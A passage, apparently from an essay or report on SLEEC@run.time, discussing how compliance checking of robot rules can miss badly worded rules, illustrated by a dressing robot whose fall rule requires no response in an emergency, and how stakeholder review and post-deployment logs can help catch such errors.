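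This is a good answer to several of the problems above, because a consistency check isn't meant to choose the stakeholders or test a microphone. It works less well for rules with the wrong meaning, because the later stages use the rules as their standard. The dressing robot's rule about falls passed the compliance check even though, as written, it requires nothing in an emergency.

Stakeholders could catch such mistakes by working through concrete cases before they approve a rule. The analysis tools behind SLEEC@run.time can already step through a rule set one situation at a time. A lawyer or nurse who saw an emergency with no required response would probably object.

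Experience after deployment can also help. The process behind SLEEC@run.time provides for revising the rules when problems appear in operation, and the software keeps logs that people can inspect. But after a fall in an emergency, the dressing robot's log would show no broken rule even if nobody had called for help, so reviewers also need to find out what happened to the user.
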